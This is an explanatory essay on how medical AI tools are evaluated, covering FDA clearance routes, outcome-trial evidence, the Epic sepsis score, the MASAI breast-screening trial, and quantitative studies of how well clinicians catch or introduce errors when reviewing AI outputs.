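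Other critics defend explanation on different grounds. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, a reply to the charge that favouring explainable systems is a "lethal prejudice", points out that clinicians may prefer a system they can understand to a more accurate one they cannot. If they ignore the more accurate system, patients gain nothing from its accuracy. A trial that measures patient outcomes would detect that loss, but a test of the software alone would not. *"Just" accuracy?* argues that fairness requires explanations when AI helps to allocate medical resources. Evidence of accuracy does not answer this objection, because a patient who is refused treatment may be owed a reason even if the ranking was correct. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviewed 34 publications on the dispute and found no consensus or trend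 towards one.

A doctor can doubt that complete transparency is necessary and still want some explanation of an AI system's answer. *Physicians' perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice* (Allgårdh, Helgesson and Kihlbom, 2026) reports interviews about AI that reads heart traces with 12 Stockholm doctors, none of whom had used it. One compared it to the troponin blood test for heart damage and thought complete transparency might be unnecessary, but still wanted to know which part of the trace the algorithm had considered.

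### The gap that the JAMA Summit identified

London was later one of more than 60 experts whom the medical journal JAMA brought together to discuss health AI. Their report, *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (Angus, Khera and colleagues, October 2025), examined the many proposed standards for monitoring AI in hospitals. These standards cover safety, such as watching for hallucinations, and compliance with process, but none covers how a hospital should find out whether patients do better. The report identifies a tacit assumption that proof of benefit is unnecessary or that tests before sale have already provided it.

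Training still matters on this view. Angus and colleagues define an AI tool as the software, its interface and the training that comes with it, and they expect poor training to make a good tool less effective. An evaluation should therefore test all three together, in the setting where people will use them. This would show a hospital whether its trained staff and software together helped patients.

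Few hospitals are equipped for such work. The report quotes Robert Califf, a former head of the FDA, who did not believe that any US health system could validate an algorithm in clinical use. He was perhaps too pessimistic about accuracy, since four health systems have now measured the accuracy of Epic's second sepsis score in live use, though they did not measure whether it saved lives.

### How many cleared devices have outcome trials

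The most complete attempt to count the missing evidence is *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, PLOS Digital Health, August 2026). The researchers combined the FDA's public list with a catalogue kept by the American College of Radiology. After removing duplicates, they counted 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025.

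They then looked for evidence in three steps:

1. An automated search of PubMed, a database of medical papers, combined each device's name and maker with outcome words such as "mortality" and "readmission".
2. A program collected trial registration numbers from the summaries that the FDA publishes for cleared devices.
3. A further PubMed search looked for papers that cited those registration numbers.

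Reviewers read the registry entries and classified each trial by its primary endpoint, the main result it was set up to measure. They counted death, serious illness, quality of life and ability to function as patient-centred, but not sensitivity, specificity and similar measures.

| Evidence found | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Link to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted on the registry | 12 | 0.9% |
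| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Patient-centred outcome evaluated | 3 | 0.2% |

Of the 34 trials, 28 had accuracy or another stand-in for benefit as their primary endpoint, and three measured process, such as workflow. Most were small, with nine enrolling fewer than 100 people and another 16 enrolling between 100 and 500. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34. Radiology had 1,059 devices and three trials, while cardiovascular medicine had 126 devices and 12 trials. The figure of 34 is slightly high, because the study's own breakdown lists four of the trials as retrospective.

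### Clearance by similarity to an earlier device

US law allows this because most AI devices reach the market through a route called 510(k). The manufacturer names a similar device already on sale, called the predicate, and shows that the new one is substantially equivalent. The manufacturer does not have to run a prospective trial or show that patients benefit. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 668 of 691 AI devices cleared by the end of 2023 had taken this route. New kinds of device without a predicate can use the De Novo route, where the manufacturer has to show safety and effectiveness independently. The highest-risk devices need full approval, which requires clinical evidence.

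A device cleared in this way can become the predicate for the next one. If nobody tested whether the first device helped patients, every later device in the chain can be cleared without that test too. Accuracy could also fall with each generation. Suppose the first product finds 90% of tumours, and reviewers accept each successor as equivalent if its detection rate is no more than three percentage points below its predicate's. After four generations, a product that finds 78% could be on sale, although no single drop looked serious. The FDA does not apply a fixed margin like this, but the example shows the risk of comparing each product only with the last one.

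Manufacturers often test accuracy. Hayes (2025), in *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*, reports that 505 of 903 AI products had a clinical performance study when the FDA cleared them. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that 68.6% of the devices it examined had a retrospective clinical analysis and 8.6% had a formal trial. The remaining 22.8% reported no clinical testing and relied on their similarity to a predicate device. Evidence about accuracy is therefore patchy, and there is almost none about patient outcomes.

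Abulibdeh and colleagues blame incentives as well as the law. Investors value a start-up for getting clearance, while a trial costs money and may produce an unwelcome result.

### What the count does not prove

*FDA-Cleared AI Faces an Evidence Gap* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) points out that the figure of three in 1,357 does not mean the other 1,354 devices are unsafe or useless. The lack of a trial does not show what effect a device has, and some devices may not need their own trial. If a program only measures the volume of a heart chamber, and a good test shows that it does so as well as a specialist, an outcome trial might add little.

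The search probably missed some evidence too. Some FDA summaries were unavailable, and a summary written for clearance is unlikely to mention a trial that began later. The search did not systematically cover unregistered studies, and companies may hold unpublished ones. The study also had no comparison group of devices without AI, so it cannot show whether AI is worse than the rest of the industry. The conclusion that "only three have been evaluated" for patient-centred outcomes therefore goes further than the method allows. A safer conclusion is that a careful public search found only three.

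A hospital that wants to buy one of these devices has no outcome evidence to consult if it cannot find a trial, whether or not one exists.

### The Epic sepsis model

Simply comparing a system's answers with the truth can reveal how often it is wrong, as it did for the first version of Epic's sepsis score. In an external validation published in 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues found that the score had low sensitivity (33%) and a low positive predictive value (12%). Abulibdeh and colleagues report that it raised alerts on 18% of all patients. Out of 1,000 patients, clinicians would therefore get alerts on 180, of whom about 22 would have sepsis, and would get no alert for about 44 others with sepsis.

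Angus and colleagues say that the score's missed cases and false alarms led to calls for mandatory evaluation before tools come into broad use. Results in later validations varied widely between sites. Tuttle and colleagues cite AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. One suspected fault was that the score used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so an alert that follows the order comes too late to help much.

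Epic's second version, released in 2022, addressed these criticisms. Wong and colleagues could compare the versions on the same patients because the old score kept running silently after the new one took over. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four health systems, and the new version's from 0.82 to 0.92. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 7% to 14% of the patients flagged by the old version had sepsis, compared with 13% to 26% of those flagged by the new one.

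This history supports the substantive view, since outsiders measured the errors and the company then produced a better model. But more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, according to Epic. A published validation protects patients only if somebody in the hospital acts on it, as supporters of procedural validation would expect.

### The MASAI trial of breast screening

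The Swedish MASAI trial provides much stronger evidence. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice. In the other group, software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists look for cancers in the images.

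The primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. These cancers are often aggressive, and some are tumours that radiologists missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) gives the final results. The detection rates below come from an earlier report of the trial, as given in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

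| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial tested non-inferiority, meaning whether AI-supported screening was not much worse than the control. The organisers had decided to accept it if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than the control group's. The AI group's rate was 0.88 times the control group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so the new method passed. The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. About 82 women in the AI group had interval cancers, compared with 93 in the control group. Even so, in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than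 100,000 women* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez called the 12% reduction clinically relevant.

The gain in sensitivity is statistically firmer, but it needs careful reading. Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found:

AI-supported reading: 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5%

Two radiologists: 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76) ≈ 74%

Most of the improvement in sensitivity comes from the extra cancers found at screening. With the control group's interval cancer rate, the AI group's sensitivity would still have been about 78%. Some cancers found at screening grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, and finding more of those would raise sensitivity without helping anyone. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* calls this an unlikely explanation for the additional cancers, because most were small and invasive and had not spread to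 the lymph nodes. Longer follow-up would provide stronger evidence.

The new method cut radiologists' reading workload by 44% in the trial, which is a good argument for it even if it prevents no interval cancers. Miranda Gómez lists the trial's limits: it was run in one country, with one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists, and it has no data on ethnicity or long-term outcomes.

MASAI can also be used to check the device count. Transpara has FDA authorisation, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, and MASAI is a registered trial. But every single-country trial that Abulibdeh and colleagues list was run in the United States, so MASAI appears to be missing from their 34. If their search missed the largest trial of AI in breast screening, it may have missed others.

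### When experts disagree about the right answer

Checking whether a system's answers are correct requires agreement on what counts as correct. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran Epic's second sepsis score silently on 198,494 hospital encounters in Massachusetts and evaluated it against three accepted definitions of sepsis.

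| Definition and its main use | Encounters counted as sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 (research) | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 (hospital quality reporting) | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event (public health surveillance) | 3,881 | 0.85 |

With the same software and patients, one definition counted more than twice as many cases as another. Which definition makes the score look best also depends on the measure, so a vendor could truthfully advertise whichever figure was most favorable. The score separated sick from healthy patients best under SEP-1, but a larger share of its alerts were correct under Sepsis-3, the definition the hospitals had used to train it.

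Evaluators can report results under every common definition of sepsis, as Dutta and colleagues did. They can also measure an outcome that doesn't depend on the definition, such as deaths among all patients on the ward. For many other tools, evaluators treat physicians' answers as correct, so any mistakes the physicians make carry over into the evaluation.

### Patients missing from the tests

Test results may not apply to patients who were left out of the tests. Of the 34 trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues found, almost all excluded children, and 42% of the cardiovascular trials excluded pregnant women. Only three trials reported results by race or ethnicity, and none reported them by language. An emergency department may still use a heart monitor on a pregnant woman even if nobody tested it on pregnant women.

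Excluding patients from a study can also inflate the reported result. Epic's second score is unreliable in a patient's first hour if there is no blood count, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour. At the University of Michigan, this removed 30% of sepsis cases. The threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases therefore caught only about 42% of all cases. Some of the excluded patients may have been so obviously ill that they needed no alert, but a hospital that expected warnings for 60% of its septic patients would get fewer.

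Supporters of substantive validation answer these problems with more testing. A hospital can run the tool on all its recent patients and break the results down by group. Small groups remain difficult to test, since a hospital that sees ten pregnant patients with sepsis a year cannot learn much from them about how well the tool works.

### The cost and speed of trials

Outcome trials have to be large because most AI tools can change outcomes only slightly. About 10% of the septic patients in Wong and colleagues' study died in hospital. Suppose better alerts could cut that to 9%, which would be a worthwhile gain. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group in a trial would need:

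n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.09 × 0.91) / 0.01² ≈ 13,500

That is about 27,000 septic patients. MetroHealth in Cleveland, one of the four health systems, recorded 1,850 eligible cases in just over a year, so it would need about 15 years to enrol that many. Thirty hospitals of its size could do it in about six months. If they randomised whole wards instead of individual patients, they would need more patients.

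Abulibdeh and colleagues propose outcome trials with at least 2,000 participants after clearance. By the same arithmetic, a trial with 2,000 septic patients would probably detect a fall in deaths from 10% to about 6.5%, but it could easily miss a smaller benefit.

Angus and colleagues accept that current trials are too slow and expensive for most AI tools, and that evaluating a tool can cost more than building it. They suggest running trials inside the electronic record system, which can assign patients at random and collect results automatically, and sharing the work across a network of hospitals. Insurers and other businesses already run quick randomised comparisons of their software, but hospitals rarely do.

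Software can also change before a trial ends. MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara, and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* has since compared it with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The new version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. The figure for interval cancers barely changed (44.5% against 45.0%). A health service could reasonably conclude that the new version is at least as good and rely on the MASAI results. This resembles the reasoning behind 510(k), except that the original version here was tested in a randomised trial.

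### Assistants with open-ended output

Large language models have too many uses to test one by one, and Angus and colleagues note that covering every reasonable use might take several trials per tool.

Outcome trials can test an assistant without anyone having to decide what a perfect summary looks like or grade thousands of answers. A health service could give the assistant to randomly chosen clinics and compare their patients' complications and emergency visits with those at other clinics. But the result would be an average over everything clinicians did with the assistant. The assistant might help with letters and do harm with drug doses, and many small improvements could hide a rare fatal error, so evaluators would still need to test the most dangerous tasks separately.

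### From test scores to clinical use

Critics also object that good test scores often fail to carry over to practice. Angus and colleagues agree that a model's accuracy on past records does not show how it will influence care. Dutta and colleagues found, for example, that the sepsis score's AUC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before a clinician first ordered a lactate test, a common early step when doctors suspect sepsis. Some of the score's apparent accuracy came from patients whom clinicians were already worried about. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the AUC fell by at most 0.03 when they counted only the time before doctors ordered lactate tests, cultures or antibiotics.

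This objection counts against relying on accuracy tests and strengthens the case for trials in real care. MASAI avoided the problem by comparing two ways of running a screening service, both staffed by radiologists. Its results therefore apply to radiologists using Transpara under particular rules about who reads what. They do not show how well the software would do alone or how another group of radiologists would use it.

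## The case for testing the clinician and the AI together

MASAI tested radiologists and software as a team, but most hospitals have no such evidence about their own staff and tools. They have an accuracy figure for the tool and licensed doctors, and they assume the two will work well together. Some researchers argue that this assumption needs its own test and that hospitals should treat clinician review like any other safeguard, relying on it only after someone has measured how many errors it catches and how many it adds.

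Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) gave an early statement of this view in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*. They argued that clinicians' vigilance is a weak defence against AI mistakes because people are prone to error, and that better design could make this vigilance more effective.

In *Clinician in the loop*, published in The BMJ, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) wrote that clinician review depends on "a fragile assumption" that doctors can look after patients and also reliably catch the errors of complex AI systems. In their example, an endocrinologist scans a patient's thyroid and sees what looks like a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If the doctor accepts the output, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If the doctor rejects it, they have to document and justify the decision, and may be liable if the lump turns out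 to be cancer. Even a doctor who is fairly sure that the AI is wrong therefore has reasons to go along with it. Neither an accuracy test of the tool nor an exam for the doctor would reveal that pressure.

### A model of joint accuracy

Three probabilities determine how often a clinician and an AI reach the right answer together:

- **a** is the probability that the AI is right.
- **c** is the probability that the clinician ends up right when the AI is wrong.
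- **w** is the probability that the clinician ends up wrong when the AI is right.

The pair can succeed in two ways. Either the AI is right and the clinician does not spoil its answer, which has probability a(1 − w), or the AI is wrong and the clinician corrects it, which has probability (1 − a)c. Adding these gives:

joint accuracy = a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c

The AI alone is right with probability a, so review changes accuracy by (1 − a)c − aw. It helps only if:

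(1 − a)c > aw

Suppose clinicians correct half of the AI's errors (c = 0.5) and wrongly override a tenth of its correct answers (w = 0.1). In 1,000 cases, an AI that is 90% accurate gets 900 right and 100 wrong. The clinicians correct 50 errors but wrongly override 90 correct answers, so the clinicians and the AI together get 860 right. With an AI that is 60% accurate, the clinicians correct 200 errors and wrongly override 60 correct answers, for a combined 740 right. The table compares these results with a clinician who scores 80% without AI.

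| AI alone | Clinician and AI together | Clinician alone | Most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 88% | 80% | AI alone |
| 90% | 86% | 80% | AI alone |
| 80% | 82% | 80% | Together |
| 60% | 74% | 80% | Clinician alone |

With these values of c and w, the clinician and the AI together are more accurate than either alone only if the AI's accuracy is between 75% and about 83%. Below that range, the clinician would do better without the tool. Above it, the clinician introduces more errors than they correct.

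Clinician review becomes harder to justify on accuracy alone as the AI improves. If the AI is 90% accurate, clinicians must be at least nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to change a right one to a wrong one, or their review will lower accuracy. At 99%, they must be at least 99 times as likely. An August 2026 essay in JAMA, reported by Medical Economics, argues partly for this reason that human correction may worsen the results of a consistently superior AI.

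The formula counts all errors equally, but some errors matter more to clinicians and patients than others. In the 90% example, clinicians correct 50 errors and introduce 90, so their review would do more good than harm if the errors they corrected were, on average, more than 1.8 times as harmful as the ones they introduced. That could happen if clinicians reliably stopped overdoses but sometimes ordered an unnecessary blood test. An evaluator therefore needs to record how serious each error was as well as how many there were.

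The clinician's own blind spots also limit c. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader improves safety only if the two readers do not fail on the same cases for the same reasons. The clinician who scores 80% alone gets 200 of the 1,000 cases wrong. If the AI's 100 errors were all among those 200, for example because both miss the same faint tumours, the clinician's own judgement would correct none of them. If there were no overlap, the clinician could correct all 100. If the two sets of errors were unrelated, about 20 would overlap and the clinician could correct the other 80. The AI would score 90% and the clinician 80% in all three situations, so a hospital cannot tell from those figures which one it is in.

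### Heart sounds and a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether clinicians notice when an AI system starts to fail. They recruited 48 people in Germany, whom they describe as physicians. Eighteen were final-year medical students, 19 were resident doctors and 11 were more experienced.

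Each participant listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds, looked at a visual display of each sound, and classified it as normal or abnormal. Half of the recordings were abnormal. An AI system gave a recommendation for each recording. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, a figure from published work on a real system, but they had edited the recommendations by hand to control how many were wrong. The AI was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with the display from a different recording, as a further clue that something had gone wrong.

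Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the sound. The other half used cognitive forcing, in which they had to record their own answer before seeing the recommendation and could then change it. The researchers expected the second group to catch more errors.

Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI would have done alone. In the other three blocks they did better than the AI, but worse than the cognitive forcing group had done before seeing the AI's advice. That group's unaided accuracy did not fall significantly from block to block, so harder recordings do not explain the decline.

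In the last block a is zero, so c equals the joint accuracy of 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. In the first block, the AI was right on nine recordings out of ten and participants scored 81%. So w, the share of correct recommendations on which participants ended up wrong, must be between 10% and 21%, whatever they did with the single wrong one. Some participants were much better than others. Scores in the last block had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, while chance alone would produce about 16 on ten yes-or-no questions.

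Few people realised that the system was failing. Afterwards, only six of the 48 (12.5%) reported without prompting that it had become less reliable, and 18 (37.5%) did so when asked about changes. Average trust in the system fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Participants in the cognitive forcing group became less confident in their own first answers as the AI got worse, although those answers were about as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% may have led people to doubt themselves instead of the software.

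Cognitive forcing did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, the group that used it scored 52%, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's advice first. With only 24 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that cognitive forcing does harm. The result still shows that a clinician can form an independent opinion and then abandon it after seeing a wrong recommendation.

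The experiment has several limits. More than a third of the participants were students, although experience did not affect the results. They judged isolated sounds in a quiet room, with no patient to examine and no vital signs. A doctor on a ward would have more information, which might help them spot errors, but would also face fatigue and time pressure. Every participant completed the blocks in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have influenced the later scores. The last block combined total failure with mismatched displays, so the researchers cannot separate their effects. Real faults may also be intermittent, or subtler than an AI that is wrong every time.

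### Two standards for successful oversight

Schlicker and colleagues propose that human oversight is successful if the clinician and AI together meet either of two criteria:

1. They are more accurate than the AI alone.
2. They are no less accurate than the clinician alone.

A pair can easily pass one test and fail the other. In the worked example, clinicians using the 90% accurate AI are right 86% of the time, which is better than clinicians alone at 80% (the second test) but worse than the AI alone at 90% (the first). With the 60% accurate AI, they are right 74% of the time, so they pass the first test and fail the second. As the AI got worse in the heart-sound experiment, the results followed much the same pattern.

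The relevant criterion depends on what the hospital would do otherwise. A hospital deciding whether to buy a tool should compare the clinician-AI pair with its clinicians as they work now. If it is deciding whether clinicians need to review a tool it already uses, it should compare the pair with the AI alone. It should choose the comparison before it sees the results, because if it accepts success on either criterion, it will reject only a pair that does worse than both the clinicians and the AI alone.

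The second criterion matters most when hospitals rely on clinicians as a safety net. If the AI breaks down, clinicians' review should at least leave patients no worse off than if the hospital had never installed it. Review did not meet that standard in the heart-sound experiment, and a test that used only a working AI would have missed this.

### How often clinicians catch wrong outputs

A pair can fail both criteria, as in a small study of autism diagnosis. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, asked 21 clinicians and trainees to decide whether children described in real medical records needed an autism evaluation. Each person judged two cases with an AI tool, which underlined relevant behaviour and suggested a diagnosis, and two without it. Participants were right in 67% of decisions without the tool and 57% with it. The tool's suggestion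 was correct in 32 of the 42 decisions made with it (76%), so the pair did worse than either the clinicians or the AI alone.

Participants were right in 4 of the 10 decisions where the tool was wrong (c = 0.40), and wrong in 12 of the 32 where it was right (w = 0.375). The formula gives 0.762 × 0.625 + 0.238 × 0.40 = 0.571, which matches the accuracy that Leroy and colleagues reported. Participants who had finished their medical training were right more often when the tool was wrong (4 of 6 decisions, against 0 of 4 for trainees), but they were also wrong more often when it was right (7 of 16, against 5 of 16). These samples are far too small to settle anything, and the overall difference between using and not using the tool was not statistically significant. The study is useful mainly as an illustration that scepticism can raise both c and w.

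*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes the best-known experiment of this kind, in which Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, at 82% and 46%, but they still misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions.

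Surgeons did little better when judging suggestions about where to cut. STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), a newsletter summary of a paper in Surgical Endoscopy, reports that 19 surgeons viewed still frames from robotic gallbladder operations with mock AI overlays suggesting an incision. They accepted 61% of the wrong overlays (43 of 71) and 77% of the correct ones. If rejecting a wrong overlay counts as being right, c is about 0.39 and w is about 0.23.

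Review stops improving on the AI once the AI's accuracy passes c / (c + w), the point where (1 − a)c equals aw. The last column of the table lists this threshold for each experiment.

| Task and reviewers | c | w | AI accuracy above which review makes results worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, inexperienced radiologists | 20% | 20% | 49% |
| Mammograms, very experienced radiologists | 46% | 18% | 72% |
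| Incision overlays, surgeons | 39% | 23% | 63% |
| Autism referrals, clinicians and trainees | 40% | 38% | 52% |

Few hospitals would knowingly buy a tool that was right only 72% of the time. On these figures, almost any tool a hospital wanted would be more accurate without review. The calculation assumes that c and w would stay the same with a better tool, which is doubtful.

Clinicians can also miss what the AI misses. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. Their median sensitivity for cancers the AI failed to mark was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them, apparently because they took the absence of a mark as evidence that there was no cancer.

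Human advisers may cause the same problem. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. This supports advocates of procedural validation who compare an AI to a colleague, but it also suggests that doctors need protection from mistaken colleagues.

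### Errors in notes and messages

Results vary more widely when clinicians check text. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), Raj Ratwani, director of a human factors centre at the US health system MedStar Health, described simulations in which physicians answered patients' messages using AI drafts. When a draft contained an error, 75% of the physicians missed it, so c was about 0.25. Ratwani attributed this to the task rather than to unusual carelessness, since people in general are poor at staying vigilant.

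Other reviewers have done much better. The review *For the record* covers software that turns speech into clinical notes, and reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an unplanted error, in which an AI draft recorded that staff had applied a splint and a dressing when they had not. Five of the six physicians who edited the draft removed the false statement, and the least experienced of the six left it in.

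Missing information can be harder to spot because the reviewer has to think of something that is not on the page. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which clinicians found 50.4% of omissions even with the source document beside them. In another study it cites, twelve radiologists had the easier task of finding missing words that they could detect from the text itself, and their individual catch rates ranged from 42% to 92%. Not every omission matters. The emergency department drafts left out six items that the same six physicians omitted 58% of the time when they wrote their notes by hand.

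These differences make sense if a reviewer's success depends on knowing something the AI does not. Doctors who have just treated a patient know whether they put on a splint, and someone editing dictated notes can often tell that a word makes no sense in its sentence. A radiologist reading a mammogram has only the image the software has already analysed. Doctors may therefore be better at checking an AI's account of their own work than its interpretation of a scan. Nobody has tested this explanation across the studies described here, which also differ in their tasks and how they count errors.

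### Learning from a tool's mistakes

Clinicians might get better at catching errors as they see how a tool's recommendations turn out. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with a total of 223 physicians. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the labels were meaningless. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

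In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered, whatever their label. The 105 physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "high" patients and 56% of the "low" ones. About 13 of the 30 "low" patients therefore went without an effective drug, so six or seven fewer of them would recover. The physicians then rated how well the drug worked for each group on a scale from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 50 for both. Their average ratings were 69.5 for the "high" group and 51 for the "low" group.

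In the second experiment the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 physicians still gave it to 78% of the "high" patients and 37% of the "low" ones. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the "high" patients and 47.2 for the "low" ones, when the correct answer was zero. They did not notice that the labels were wrong or that the drug was useless.

The labels affected which outcomes the physicians saw. In the first experiment, a typical physician treated about 27 "high" patients, of whom 19 recovered, and 17 "low" patients, of whom 12 recovered. The recovery rate was the same, but someone who remembered the number of recoveries instead of the rate would conclude that the drug worked better in the "high" group. The more often physicians treated "low" patients, the more effective they thought the drug was for those patients. This is consistent with the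 explanation, though the design cannot prove it.

In the first experiment, Vinas and colleagues also asked physicians about their attitudes to AI and how reliable the labels seemed. Neither detectably affected how often physicians gave the drug, so a hospital could not assume that sceptical staff would be safer.

The participants were self-described doctors recruited through an online survey platform. They had no medical knowledge that applied to the invented disease, and nobody told them whether the AI had been validated, so it was fairly reasonable to follow its labels at first. This does not explain why their final ratings differed so much from the recoveries they had seen. A clinician in a real hospital would know more about the disease but would often learn the outcome weeks later or not at all. If doctors struggle to detect a useless label after 60 immediate results, a hospital should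 not expect them to detect one from scattered cases, so someone needs to compare the AI's outputs with patients' outcomes for them.

### The effect of artificial error rates

In most of these experiments, the AI was wrong far more often than a good clinical tool would be. It was wrong on half of the 40 heart sounds, on 30% of the mammograms after the first ten, and in 24% of the autism decisions that used it. The percentages in STITCHES imply that about three in ten of the surgical overlays were wrong.

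Researchers deliberately insert wrong AI outputs into these tests because natural errors can be too rare to study. If clinicians catch about half of the wrong outputs, researchers need about 96 of them to estimate that rate to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence. Clinicians would have to review about 320 cases to encounter that many if 30% of outputs are wrong, and about 4,800 if 2% are.

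If the AI is wrong more often in a study than in practice, the pair will look less accurate than it would be in practice. With the catch rate and spoiling rate from the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists would score about 71% with an AI that was wrong 30% of the time, but about 80% with one that was wrong 5% of the time. Readers of such a study should therefore take c and w from it and put their own tool's accuracy into the formula.

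Even then, c and w may change with the error rate. AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when an AI rarely makes mistakes, and then miss the few it does make. People who see an error every few minutes in an experiment may grow suspicious and catch more errors than they would after six months with a reliable tool. They may also reject more correct advice, which would make w too high. But participants also know that no patient will suffer if they are careless, and they usually have less information than they would at work, so the measured catch rate could instead be too low. The size of these effects is unknown, so an experimental catch rate is a rough guide to the catch rate on a ward.

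Errors that researchers invent may also be easier or harder to catch than real ones. For example, an overlay in an obviously wrong place is easier to notice than one that is a centimetre off.

For some tools, though, a high error rate is realistic. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) examined notes from three AI scribes already in use, which listen to a consultation and draft the record. They used two AI models to try to refute every suspected error, and counted only the important errors that survived. After they set aside invented identities and dates, which a connected patient record would have filled in, 24.8% of notes still contained at least one such error. This figure depends heavily on the method. With a single model as judge, 28% or 55% of the notes were flagged, depending on the model. Still, a doctor who signs 20 such notes a day might meet several with errors,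 so experiments in which the AI makes many errors may describe this doctor's work fairly well.

### Testing the pair

Critics of this view can point out that clinicians usually do better with AI than without it. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies published between 2015 and October 2025. Of the 87 that compared clinicians working with and without AI, 76 reported positive results. Strong and colleagues warn against reading this count as an average effect, because the studies measured different things, often in controlled settings, and few followed patients' outcomes.

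Clinicians can get these results even if they are poor at catching the tool's errors. In the worked example, a tool that is 90% accurate raises a clinician's accuracy from 80% to 86%. A researcher would report this as a success, although the clinician misses half of the tool's errors. The benefit comes from the tool being right most of the time, and it would disappear if the tool's accuracy fell below 75%. Many studies also leave out the comparison with the AI alone. Of the 67 diagnostic studies in the review that compared clinicians with and without AI, only 36 reported how the AI did by itself.

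The evidence on language models is less encouraging. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those who could use GPT-4, which newer models have since overtaken, had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians gained almost nothing from a tool that outperformed them. A 2026 meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues, summarised in *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, found that clinicians sometimes did better with language models, but the estimates were too imprecise to show whether the benefit would appear in other settings.

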